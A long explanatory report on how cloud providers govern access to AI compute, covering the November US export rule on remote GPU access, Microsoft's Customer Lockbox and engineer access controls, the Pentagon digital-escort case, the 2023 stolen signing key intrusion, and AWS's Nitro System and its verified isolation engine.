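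The rule's licence requirement attaches to the chips, so it controls remote access less directly than AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) suggests when it describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. Wiley's lawyers think the bureau's old position on cloud computing partly survives. US export law covers later transfers of a controlled item within a foreign country as well as its first shipment, and the new rule extends this to a change of use. A data centre that bought its chips legally needs a licence if it later starts serving a large Chinese customer. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this applies even if the operator had no part in the original sale. Operators also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American parts.

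The bureau will decide on licences case by case, which is more lenient than its treatment of sales. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, kept a presumption that the bureau would refuse exports to Chinese-owned companies outside China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Europe might therefore find it easier to get permission to rent a large block of chips than to buy one.

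Another part of the November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. This exemption does not cover the remote-access licence.

### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

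The rule defines "significant" as more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate, adjusted for how precise the numbers are:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number.

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If a chip can work at several levels of precision, the highest TPP counts. Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU for AI, can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is therefore equal to about 758 H100s (12,000,000 / 15,824).

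| Hardware | TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 15,800 | 0.13% |
| One server with eight H100s | 127,000 | 1.1% |
| The example company's 64 GPUs, if they are H100s | 1.01 million | 8.4% |
| 2,048 H800s, used to train DeepSeek-V3 | 32.4 million | 270% |

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with the same calculating speed but slower connections between chips. Training took 2.8 million GPU-hours, or a little under two months, according to DeepSeek's technical report on V3 (2024). A cluster just below the threshold would need about five months if it ran equally efficiently. The rule therefore lets Chinese companies rent enough capacity for a training run of that size, though a slower one, but leading models now take far more computing power.

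TPP measures speed and does not accumulate over time, so a customer that rents 800 H100s for a week is above the threshold, while one that rents 700 for a year is below it. Customers also need fewer chips to reach the threshold with each new generation. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them exceed it.

### What an operator has to do

An operator that already provided this much computing power to covered companies has 90 days from the rule's start, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. Otherwise it will "face future export restrictions". The 90-day period is much longer than the four days between Nayara's listing and the interruption of its email, and is enough time for the example company to finish its two-week run six times.

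The operator first has to find out who its customers are. Its control plane records which account rents which machines, but an account name and a credit card do not show who owns the customer. The bureau requires data centres to investigate direct and indirect ownership and control. A company registered in Singapore with a Singaporean address is covered if its ultimate parent is in Beijing. The rule also covers indirect access, so an operator that sells to a reseller needs to know who the reseller's customers are. The operator has to repeat these checks because a takeover could turn an ordinary customer into a covered one mid-contract.

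The operator then has to add up what the covered customers use. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. For example, a Chinese games company might rent 450 H100s at one of an operator's two linked sites, while the Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese AI company rents 350 at the other. Covered use at each site is well below the threshold, at 7.1 million and 5.5 million TPP, but the combined total is 12.7 million.

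The bureau's explanation of the rule leaves unclear whether the operator has to combine different customers in this way. It refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". If each customer counted separately, neither would come close to the threshold. A cautious operator would add them together until the bureau clarifies the point.

In the example, the operator could comply by reducing the two customers' combined use by 42 GPUs, to 758. Cloud providers already check requests for new machines against quotas, so the operator could set one quota for all covered accounts across both sites. It could also separate the sites, as Morrison Foerster suggests operators consider, but it would lose the efficiency of running them as one. A scheduler that moves jobs between regions, like Microsoft's Project Forge, would probably make every site it uses part of a single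 linked data centre.

An operator that wants to stay above the threshold has to apply for a licence. If the bureau refuses, the operator has to shrink the service or end it.

One exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips. Online shops and social media companies need no licence for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that users see. An operator that rents out bare virtual machines can't easily tell whether 1,000 GPUs are training a recommender system or a language model. It can ask the customer and look at how the machines use power and exchange data, but it would have to inspect the job itself to be sure. It can't do that if confidential computing hides the job's memory from the host.

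### Early effects and objections

Suppliers reacted before the deadline. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. The figure combines delays with cancellations, so the lasting loss could be much smaller. In *No Red Flags* (2026), Nanos, Patel and Sherman, who write for the firm, say suppliers and investors have been pulling back from business related to China.

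Cloud providers also face pressure from Nvidia. According to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026), Nvidia reportedly told them in early November, before the bureau published the rule, to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. A provider that depends on Nvidia for its next chips has to take such a condition seriously, whatever the law requires.

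SemiAnalysis expects Chinese AI developers to train their models in China and run the finished models on chips abroad. This is plausible because a finished model can run at many small, unconnected sites, each below the threshold. A large training run needs closely connected chips, so it is much harder to keep below the threshold.

The rule does not address chips that have already reached China illegally. Nanos and colleagues estimate that these amount to more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia hardware. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so a cluster at the threshold of 758 H100s needs about one megawatt. The smuggled chips would therefore need roughly 1,500 times as much power as that cluster.

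The law firm Morrison Foerster says that the bureau makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier services to Chinese companies were legal. The legality of those services matters to operators that relied on the bureau's advice of 2009 and 2014. As recently as May 2026, the bureau told legitimate data centre operators that, "until further notice", its guidance that month did not require them to stop using their chips. The firm also suggests that companies comment on the rule's threshold and its method of adding up sites, which they can do until 19 January 2027.

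The government also made the rule in an unusual way. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Department used a 2018 law to issue it without asking for comments first. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written.

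Many lawmakers, by contrast, think US export controls are still too weak. The House of Representatives has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would extend the controls to remote access by law. This would make the policy harder to reverse, because the executive branch can change its own rules quickly. For example, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, in January 2025. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the November rule formally repeals it.

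The bureau argues mainly that remote access would otherwise defeat the limits on sales. It says that rented chips could help hostile governments develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. If those risks justify banning a company from buying 1,000 chips, it makes little sense to let the same company rent them. But a cloud provider can cap or end a rented job at any time, while a job running on a company's own chips is hard for anyone else to stop. The rule also pushes Chinese developers towards chips in China, where the US is less able to observe and interrupt their work.

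### Compute providers as enforcers

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and six co-authors argue that companies that rent out large amounts of computing power should help governments enforce AI regulation. Training an advanced model takes thousands of chips, and few companies can supply them. A government that could not monitor every AI developer could still enforce its rules through these suppliers, much as it uses banks to detect money laundering.

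Heim and his co-authors give providers four roles. As securers, they protect models and infrastructure from theft and attack. As record keepers, they note who uses large amounts of computing power and report it when the law requires. As verifiers, they check what customers declare about their work. As enforcers, they act against customers who break the rules, for example by limiting their access to computing power.

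Much of this would not require a provider to read customers' data. Heim and his co-authors argue that information providers mostly have already can show how much computing power a job has used and whether it is a large training run or a finished model answering users. For the amount, the provider multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the hours they ran and the share of their capacity that the job used. The example company's run, on 64 H100s for two weeks at 40% of full speed, would come to:

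64 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 1,209,600 seconds ≈ 3 × 10²² operations.

The paper uses a US executive order of October 2023 as its case study. The order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, more than 3,000 times as many as in the example company's run. It also required the Commerce Department to propose rules for cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report such runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the reporting rules for cloud providers had taken effect.

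US policy still relies on providers as gatekeepers. Under its January 2026 policy, the bureau may consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, but the buyer must screen remote users and prevent unauthorised access. The applicant must also list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. The November rule goes further by requiring operators to find out who owns their customers and to limit or end the service. In the paper's terms, operators have become record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

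### Does this give one government a switch over other countries' AI?

The cloud industry's concentration makes providers useful to regulators, and also to whichever government has power over them. The three largest cloud providers are American, as is Nvidia, which designs most of the chips their foreign competitors use. Under the November rule, a Malaysian company may need US government permission to serve a Chinese customer from a data centre in Malaysia, even if Malaysian law allows it. The bureau threatens import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system for countries that tolerate evasion.

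The November rule also differs from what Heim and his co-authors wanted, which was for regulators to know about large training runs because these may produce dangerous models. The bureau selects customers mainly by where their owners are based. A Chinese-owned company that designs medicines on 800 H100s needs a licence, while a French or American company training a far more dangerous model on 50,000 does not. The rule may be defensible as policy towards a military rival, but it isn't AI safety regulation, and countries that would accept AI safety regulation may reasonably refuse to adopt this rule.

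The US government depends on the operator to turn off a chip in Malaysia, because the rule gives the government no way to do so itself. It influences the operator by controlling its future supply of chips. An operator will probably obey if it needs new Nvidia chips every year, but has less reason to if it is content with the chips it has or can buy Chinese ones. Smaller customers also stay below the threshold. The example company could have a Chinese parent and still train on its 64 GPUs, as long as other covered customers did not use up the operator's allowance.

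The US government can reach American cloud companies more easily because it can punish them directly. Sanctions also have no 12-million threshold, so if the US sanctioned a foreign AI laboratory, an American provider would have to stop serving it, however small its job. Khan's case shows that such an order can affect an official of an international court in a country allied with the US. In Nayara's case, pressure from Europe affected a company in India, so this isn't only an American power.

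Each cut-off also gives others a reason to leave, as the court did when it chose openDesk. But replacing office software is much easier than replacing tens of thousands of advanced GPUs, so a country that depends on foreign providers for AI could stay exposed for years.

Heim and his co-authors consider international cooperation essential, partly because developers could otherwise move to providers in countries with laxer rules. Cooperation would also ease the worry that a government could cut customers off at will, if several governments had to agree on the grounds for a cut-off and the customer received notice and could appeal to someone other than the government that ordered it. Record keeping needs fewer such protections than enforcement because a mistaken report does not stop anyone's work.

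The November rule has no such international check. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the group of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The bureau can also change the threshold or the class of covered customers by issuing another rule that takes effect on publication. By then, operators will have identified their customers' owners and set up quotas for them, so they could apply the new limits within days.

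## Microsoft's engineer access controls and Customer Lockbox

Microsoft can disable a subscription without seeing the customer's data, but its engineers sometimes have to look at that data to repair a fault. Engineers must request privileges each time they need them, and customers can turn on Customer Lockbox, which requires the customer's consent for some of these requests.

These controls suit ordinary support cases. They are weaker if the person supervising an engineer can't judge the engineer's work, as happened in the US Defense Department's cloud. They also did not stop the hackers who used a stolen key to enter Microsoft's email service in 2023.

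### A support request from ticket to log

Suppose the example company trains its model on eight Azure virtual machines, and one of them keeps losing its connection to the disk that holds the checkpoints. The company's staff can't find the cause, so they open a support ticket. A Microsoft engineer first tries standard diagnostic tools and the data that Azure generates about its own operation, which are enough in most support cases.

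If it isn't, the engineer needs more privileges. Microsoft says that by default its engineers have no standing access to customers' content and no permanent privileges on the systems that run its services. Instead, they request just-in-time access, which Microsoft grants for one purpose and a limited time. They must also use a separate administrator account and a secured workstation, so stealing an engineer's everyday password shouldn't be enough to gain these privileges.

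If the company has turned on Customer Lockbox, the request goes through these steps, according to Microsoft's guide to the feature:

1. The engineer asks the just-in-time service for extra permissions. The service checks which resources the request covers, how much permission it involves and how securely the engineer has signed in.
2. For some requests, a manager at Microsoft, such as the head of the support team, must also approve.
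3. If the repair requires direct access to customer data, the service puts the request on hold, and Microsoft emails the company's approvers.
4. An approver signs in to the Azure portal, reads the request and the original ticket, and approves or denies it. If nobody answers within four days, the request expires and the engineer gets no access.
5. After an approval, the engineer has access for the period stated in the request.
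6. Azure records in the customer's logs that Microsoft made the request and whether the customer approved it, denied it or let it expire.

The subscription owner can approve a request, and so can anyone to whom the company has given the approver role. Azure ignores roles assigned after the request starts. The company should have several approvers, because if the fault has stopped the whole job and nobody answers, all 64 GPUs could stand idle for four days and the machine would still be broken.

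The log entries in the last step record the decision, but not what the engineer did afterwards. Other records may provide some of this information. Microsoft's announcement of Lockbox for Azure says that software on the customer's virtual machines can log activity there. *Customer Lockbox*, guidance from Australia's signals intelligence agency (ASD), says that records for Microsoft's office software, Microsoft 365, include the date, the IP address of the engineer's computer and the name of each action. These records identify the engineer only as "Microsoft Operator", so the customer cannot tell who performed the action.

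### Which AI services Lockbox covers

Lockbox for Azure is off by default. A Global Administrator, the customer's most powerful type of administrator, has to turn it on for the whole organisation, not just a single subscription (Miller, 2026, *Azure Lockbox Helps Customers Control Data Access by Microsoft*). The feature is free but requires a support plan from Microsoft, which may exclude companies that buy their Azure support elsewhere.

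What happens when Lockbox is off is less clear. According to ASD, Microsoft's engineers can then access a customer's Microsoft 365 content with internal approval alone. In announcing the Azure feature, Microsoft said it "has always obtained customer consent for access". The two descriptions concern different products, and Microsoft may have meant consent that customers gave while discussing a support ticket. In both cases, a customer without Lockbox depends on Microsoft's staff to ask for consent.

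Microsoft's list of services covered by Customer Lockbox includes virtual machines, storage, Kubernetes (a system for running software across many machines), Azure AI Services and OpenAI's models on Azure. The example company's rented machines and stored checkpoints would therefore be covered. Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's managed service for training models, is not on the list, and Microsoft's security baseline for that service marks Customer Lockbox as unsupported.

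The company would therefore lose some protection if it moved its training from bare virtual machines to the managed service. Lockbox would probably still apply to an engineer's request to open the checkpoints in Azure's storage service, but it would not apply to an engineer working inside the managed training service.

Microsoft's baseline for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, also marks Lockbox as unsupported, but warns that its guidance may be out of date. Foundry is built on other Azure services, and Lockbox covers some of them, including OpenAI's models. Whether a customer can approve an engineer's request for access may therefore depend on which of these services the engineer needs to access.

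Lockbox also works differently in Microsoft's other products. Microsoft's *Securely access customer data by using Customer Lockbox in Power Platform* describes its use in a set of tools for building business applications with little code. There, an approval always lasts eight hours, and the customer can't revoke it early.

| | Azure | Power Platform | Microsoft 365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer | 4 days | 4 days | Not stated by ASD |
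| Length of access | Stated in each request | 8 hours | Up to 4 hours after approval |
| Cost | Free with an Azure support plan | Needs certain premium licences | Needs a paid licence |

In Power Platform, Lockbox does not apply to AI features that use Azure's OpenAI service unless their documentation says otherwise. It also does not apply when Microsoft's staff review data that a customer has shared for Copilot AI features.

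If the administrator who approves or denies a Power Platform request lacks a particular premium licence, the decision does not appear in the audit log. Microsoft normally keeps these logs for one year, so a customer who becomes suspicious more than a year later may find no record unless it has bought longer storage.

### When Microsoft doesn't have to ask

Microsoft's Azure guide lists several situations in which engineers can proceed without a Lockbox request. The broadest is an emergency outside normal procedures, in which Microsoft has to act urgently to restore a service, prevent the loss or corruption of customers' data, or "investigate a security or abuse incident". Microsoft says such events are rare and mostly don't require access to customer data, but the guide gives no figures.

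The mention of abuse matters because the customer may be the suspect. If Microsoft urgently investigated a training job that looked like cryptocurrency mining, an engineer could examine the customer's data without a Lockbox request, and the customer would have no chance to explain first. The Power Platform guide also excludes emergencies from Lockbox but doesn't mention abuse investigations.

An exclusion only removes the need for the customer's approval. Microsoft's other promises still apply, such as the privacy commitments it cited when it investigated the Israeli military unit without opening the unit's files.

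Customer Lockbox also doesn't apply when engineers see customer data by accident. For example, a network engineer may capture some of a customer's data while recording traffic to find a fault. Microsoft says this rarely exposes meaningful amounts of data and suggests customer-managed keys as extra protection. These keys protect stored data but do little for data crossing the network. Microsoft encrypts most of its network traffic, but a recording of unencrypted traffic between the machines in a training job could contain parts of the model.

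Legal demands for data don't trigger a Lockbox request either, so the example company wouldn't learn about a warrant from Lockbox and couldn't block it by pressing "Deny".

Microsoft decides whether a situation is an emergency, and the customer has no say beforehand. Microsoft also decides whether a repair requires direct access to customer data. If the just-in-time service classifies an engineer's request as not requiring that access, the customer never receives the request.

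Microsoft says outside auditors check its rules for engineers' access as part of SOC 2, a common type of audit of how companies protect data. These audits provide some control after the fact, but they test whether a company's procedures work in general and don't show the example company whether anyone opened its checkpoints on a particular day. The transparency logs that some customers receive are more useful for this, because they help the customer work out which data an engineer could have seen.

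### The Pentagon's digital escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems for nearly a decade. The systems held data just below the classified level, including material that directly supports military operations. The department requires people who handle such data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft therefore had US staff with security clearances, called "digital escorts", carry out the foreign engineers' instructions.

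An engineer in China would file a ticket, and an escort in the US would accept it. The two then met on a video call, where the engineer briefly described the job, such as updating a firewall, and sent the commands. The escort pasted them into the government's system. A team of about 50 escorts at one contractor, Insight Global, handled hundreds of these interactions each month.

Many escorts couldn't tell what the commands did. In January 2025, Insight Global advertised an escort job starting at $18 an hour. The main requirement was a security clearance, and technical skills were preferred but not required. One escort told ProPublica that training couldn't give escorts the skills they lacked because the work varied too widely.

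A supervisor without these skills has to rely on the engineer's own description of the commands. If an engineer sent a script (a file of commands that the computer runs in order) called "fix_servers.sh" and it did something malicious, the escorts "would have no idea", according to Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system. The script might repair the servers and also contain one line, among hundreds, that lets an outsider into the network.

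An unskilled escort is still better than none. The escort can see if passwords or customer data appear on the screen, and can end the session if something looks wrong. Erickson said the arrangement provides "a recording and a witness". This may deter an engineer who fears getting caught, but the recording only helps if someone competent examines it after the command has run.

Microsoft told ProPublica that escorts were only one of several safeguards. It said that foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, that escorts received special training, and that automated reviews checked code for vulnerabilities. An employee in the US also reviewed requests through an internal process called "Lockbox", which is separate from the customer's approval. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the escort model, considered the remaining risk minimal. ProPublica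 did not establish that any engineers had misused their position.

These other safeguards may have caught some malicious commands, but they don't strengthen the escort's own check. US government guidance on maintenance work already called for technically qualified people to supervise uncleared staff.

Customer Lockbox has a related weakness, because the approver at the example company decides before the engineer starts work and doesn't see the commands. The approver can judge whether the request makes sense, since the company knows whether it reported a broken disk. But only Microsoft's limits on the engineer's permissions can keep the engineer from doing more than the repair requires.

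### What the government knew and what changed

Microsoft said it had disclosed the escorts to the government. ProPublica then obtained the 125-page security plan Microsoft submitted to the Defense Department in February 2025. The plan describes how screened operators escort "non-screened personnel", but doesn't mention China or foreign engineers. John Sherman, the department's former chief information officer, said he hadn't known about the practice. The government had accepted a plan without understanding what it allowed, so its approval did little to control the risk.

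Microsoft hired and paid Kratos, the firm that assessed its compliance. Kratos denied that this influenced its conclusions. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, but not directly to federal officials.

Within days of the first report, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the Defense Department's cloud. ProPublica had found the same arrangement in a separate government cloud used by parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments, and Microsoft then promised similar steps there. AWS and Oracle said they didn't use staff in China for federal customers, and Google said it had no escort programme.

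In August, according to ProPublica, the Pentagon sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern, opened an investigation into the engineers' work and ordered an outside audit. ProPublica also reported that the Pentagon changed its rules for all cloud providers in September. Foreign engineers may still work on Pentagon systems under escort unless they come from countries the US considers adversaries. Escorts must now be technically qualified in the system concerned, which addresses their main weakness. The logs must identify both the escort and the engineer and record the commands they ran, which makes a later investigation easier.

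Congress then put part of the ban into the annual defence law, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Sources differ on whom it covers. ProPublica writes that it bars people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but elsewhere refers to people based in such countries. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* says it bars citizens of those countries. The distinction would matter for a Chinese citizen who works for Microsoft in Ireland. At the end of December, the Pentagon did not answer ProPublica's question about how its inquiries were progressing.

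Microsoft is introducing Data Guardian for European customers. Microsoft says that staff who live in Europe will approve and monitor, in real time, all remote access by its engineers to the systems that hold those customers' data. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Expands Protections and Controls for Sovereign Cloud* (2026), a new tamper-resistant log, the Production Touch Ledger, will record who entered these systems and what they did.

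This would give customers a better record than the Lockbox log. As with the escorts, however, the live supervision will be only as good as the supervisors' understanding of the commands. It also matters who employs the supervisors, because an outside firm's employees would probably find it easier to refuse a request from Microsoft. Microsoft describes them as its own personnel, whereas Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud*, refers to oversight by an EU partner.

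### The stolen signing key

Approval steps only restrict people who have to request access. In May 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government bypassed them by using a Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials.

When a user signs in to a cloud service, an identity system checks the password and issues a token, a short digital statement of who the user is, signed with a secret key. An email service, for example, checks that signature instead of the password, then opens the mailbox of the user named in the token. Anyone who holds the signing key can therefore create a valid token in another person's name.

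According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the group used forged tokens to enter mailboxes at 22 organisations, along with 503 personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Board, a US government body that investigated major cyber incidents, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion.

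Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. The company replaced such keys by hand but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. No automatic alert warned staff that the old key was still active. The key should have worked only for consumer email, but a flaw in how Microsoft's software checked tokens let it open business and government accounts too. Together, the key and the flaw gave the hackers access to almost any account on Microsoft's Exchange Online email service.

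Just-in-time access and Lockbox would not have helped, because they control how Microsoft's staff reach customer data, and no Microsoft engineer had requested access. The hackers got in the way a customer would, using forged tokens that the email service accepted as if they came from the mailbox owners.

The only use of this key that the Board describes is against email. A stolen key that worked across Azure would be far more dangerous for an AI developer. Its holder could pose as the example company's administrator, download the checkpoints, delete the machines and perhaps approve a Lockbox request. A customer-managed encryption key might not stop this, because a key service also relies on the identity system to determine who may use the encryption key.

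The same reasoning applies to Microsoft itself, which must hold signing keys to run its identity system. Its approval steps restrain individual engineers much more than the company. There is no sign that Microsoft has ever forged a token to read a customer's data. But only its internal rules, its contracts and the law stop it from doing so, and a customer's Lockbox setting adds nothing to these.

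### Who noticed the intrusion

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the break-in in June 2023, when an alert written by the department's security staff went off. The alert was based on a log that recorded each time someone opened emails, then available only to customers who paid for a premium service. Most of the other victims depended on Microsoft to tell them they had been breached. The Board recommended that cloud providers supply the logs needed to detect intrusions by default and at no extra charge.

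The unusual activity appeared in a log of every access to the data, and would not have appeared in a log of engineers' access alone. This gives the example company a reason to record every read of its checkpoints, including those by its own employees, and to set an alert for downloads that don't match its training schedule. Such a record could reveal the use of a forged identity, which would never appear in a list of Lockbox requests.

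Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the hackers obtained the key. In September 2023 it said the most likely source was a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved after a failure. It soon realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, but didn't correct the statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. When the Board finished its report that month, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had stolen the key.

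The Board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and noted that other cloud providers had security controls Microsoft lacked. Joyce (2024), a member of the Board, wrote soon afterwards in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had seen the company make a significant effort to improve its basic security. Replacing keys automatically would be one useful improvement, because a stolen key stops working once the provider retires it. The stolen Microsoft key still worked seven years after the company created it.

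### What Microsoft could change alone

Microsoft writes the rules for most of these controls and runs the software that enforces them.

| Control | Kind of safeguard | Could Microsoft change it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Just-in-time access | Approval requirement, within Microsoft | Yes |
| Customer Lockbox | Approval requirement, by the customer | Partly: the customer turns it on, but Microsoft sets the covered services and exclusions |
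| Data Guardian | Approval requirement, by staff in Europe | Yes |
| Lockbox and transparency logs | Access log | Yes |
| Production Touch Ledger | Access log | Yes for future entries, but changes to old ones should be detectable |
| Pentagon rules on foreign engineers | Approval requirement and access log, backed by law | No |

An individual contract could limit Microsoft's freedom to make these changes, for example by guaranteeing Lockbox for certain services. Google Cloud offers a similar approval feature, while Amazon has tried to reduce the need for approvals by building hosts that its staff can't log in to.

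If Microsoft added an exclusion to its published guide, anyone could find it by comparing the old and new versions. A change in how the just-in-time service decides which requests involve customer data would be harder to notice. The example company might receive fewer requests and assume that its machines needed fewer repairs.

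## Amazon's Nitro System: hosts that staff cannot log in to

Microsoft limits its engineers' access to customers' data with approvals and time limits. For its virtual machines, AWS instead built hosts that its engineers cannot log in to. It introduced this design, the Nitro System, in 2017. According to AWS (2024), every machine type that its main computing service, EC2, has launched since the beginning of 2018 runs on Nitro.

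If one of the example company's machines kept losing its connection to a disk, an AWS engineer could not log in to the host to look for the cause. AWS says that in the rare cases where this prevents a diagnosis, it works with the customer to reproduce the fault on separate test hardware. AWS accepts this inconvenience in exchange for a technical restriction that no operator can bypass. But the restriction depends on software that AWS can replace while the company's job is running.

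### How the host works

Most hypervisors give an administrator full control of the server. AWS splits that control among several small computers inside the server. The customer's job runs on the main board, while separate Nitro cards, with their own chips and software, handle networking, network disks and local disks. One of these cards, the Nitro Controller, is the only link between the host and the control plane.

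The cards also encrypt the disks and much of the network traffic between machines. AWS says the keys are unencrypted only in the cards' memory, which neither its operators nor code on the main processors can access.

The hypervisor, which runs on the main board, has no network software, general file system or shell (the program in which an administrator types commands). An intruder who found a bug in it would therefore have few tools to work with.

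A third component, the Nitro Security Chip, stops the main processors from altering the server's firmware, the basic software that starts the hardware. When the server starts, the chip keeps the main processors from running until the controller has checked the firmware. The controller also checks its own software. If that software has changed, the controller cannot decrypt the data it needs to continue, and AWS takes the server out of service.

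AWS's *Passive communications design* describes how the hypervisor only answers the controller, which only answers the control plane. Neither starts a connection, so the control plane has to fetch even the host's logs. If either tried to send something out unasked, AWS would treat it as a sign of a fault or a break-in.

### What the commands can still do

Operators who maintain a host have to use a fixed set of commands, none of which returns customer data. The commands that AWS mentions in its public documents can:

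- launch, start, stop and terminate virtual machines
- start, stop and reset whole servers that customers rent without a hypervisor
- attach a network disk to a running machine
- collect performance measurements and the log of earlier commands.

Many of these commands normally come from the control plane's software. AWS lets each part of that software, and each group of operators, use only the commands it needs.

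In *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, Redford and Kuan (2023) reviewed the design for NCC Group, a British security firm. They found that an operator's permissions expire quickly and that quotas limit how many resources the operator can affect in a given period. A malicious operator could therefore do about as much damage as a small hardware failure.

That is little for AWS but a lot for the example company, because stopping one of its eight machines stops all 64 GPUs. The quotas also apply only to individual operators, so AWS itself can still suspend the company's whole account.

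The design also bars operators from moving a customer's data to another machine or environment. *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, from Amazon Science, includes migration among the hypervisor's tasks, so AWS's software may still move the data. Both can be true if the software moves virtual machines only between Nitro hosts, where operators can't read the data either.

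### The NCC Group review

AWS commissioned the review in late 2022 (Redford 2023, *Public Report*) and presumably paid for it. Redford and Kuan interviewed several Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, and read internal design documents on an AWS system without taking copies. AWS had blacked out parts of one document.

They concluded that the architecture fully supported all seven of AWS's claims. Liguori's *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* lists the claims in English.

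| AWS's claim | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Staff cannot log in to a host | Hosts have no command interface, and staff cannot add one |
| No administrative command can access customer content on a host | No command can read content or move it to where someone could |
| Staff cannot access content on local disks or encrypted network disks | The commands offer no way to do so, but customers may still choose unencrypted network disks |
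| Staff cannot access encrypted network data | Staff cannot obtain the keys or turn the encryption off |
| Every administrative command needs authentication and authorisation | Each permission covers only certain resources and soon expires |
| AWS logs every use of these commands | The log includes failed attempts, and AWS monitors it for suspicious patterns |
| Hosts run only tested, signed software from an authorised deployment service | No employee can put code directly on a host |

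This is good evidence that AWS did not plan an access path for its staff, if the engineers and documents were accurate. It is much weaker evidence about the software on the hosts, because Redford and Kuan ran no tests and did not examine the code in depth. The review excluded the hypervisor, the cards and their software, EC2's control services and the physical security of the data centres. The reviewers wrote that they could not confirm that the system as built matched its design.

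An architecture review of this kind would miss an undocumented access path or a programming error that exposed memory. This one describes the design as of early 2023, and Redford and Kuan gave no assurance about later changes, whether AWS chose to make them or was forced to.

They also argued that AWS's employees have no reason to want customers' data, and that accessing it would conflict with the company's business goals. This is convincing for ordinary maintenance, but less so when a government demands the data or when the customer is training a model that competes with Amazon's own.

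### The Isolation Engine proof

In June 2026 AWS released the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small program that isolates virtual machines from each other. AWS has mathematically proved that much of it works correctly, which the NCC review could not show for any of Nitro's code.

The engine sits beneath the hypervisor and controls the tables that determine which parts of the host's memory each virtual machine can use (Mulligan, 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*). The hypervisor still determines when to create, move or schedule a virtual machine, but it no longer has direct access to the machine's memory. It has to send requests to the engine, which checks each one before acting.

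AWS wrote the engine in a restricted form of the programming language Rust and specified exactly what each call to it should do. Its researchers then used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof, to show that the code meets the specification. The models and proofs came to about 330,000 lines, up from 260,000 in December 2025. According to *Isabelle/HOL*, an ordinary laptop could check a quarter of a million lines in half an hour, so anyone with the files could repeat the check with little computing power.

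Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, groups the results into four properties:

- Confidentiality and integrity mean that nobody without authorisation can read or change a machine's private data.
- Functional correctness means that each verified call does what its specification requires.
- The absence of runtime errors means that the code never fails on an unexpected value.
- Memory safety means that the code never reads or writes outside the memory meant for it.

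Confidentiality is the hardest of these to define. AWS uses a principle called noninterference. Let s and t be two possible states of the host that look the same to an observer outside the virtual machine, written s ≈ t. For every step the engine takes, the following must hold:

if s ≈ t, then step(s) ≈ step(t).

Suppose s and t differ only in the weights of the example company's model. If they still look the same to the observer after the step, the observer has learned nothing about the weights. A step would reveal a private value if it made something visible depend on that value. For example, if the step set a public number to 1 only when a secret number was 1, the observer could work out the secret number. The proof allows exceptions for information that a machine is permitted to release.

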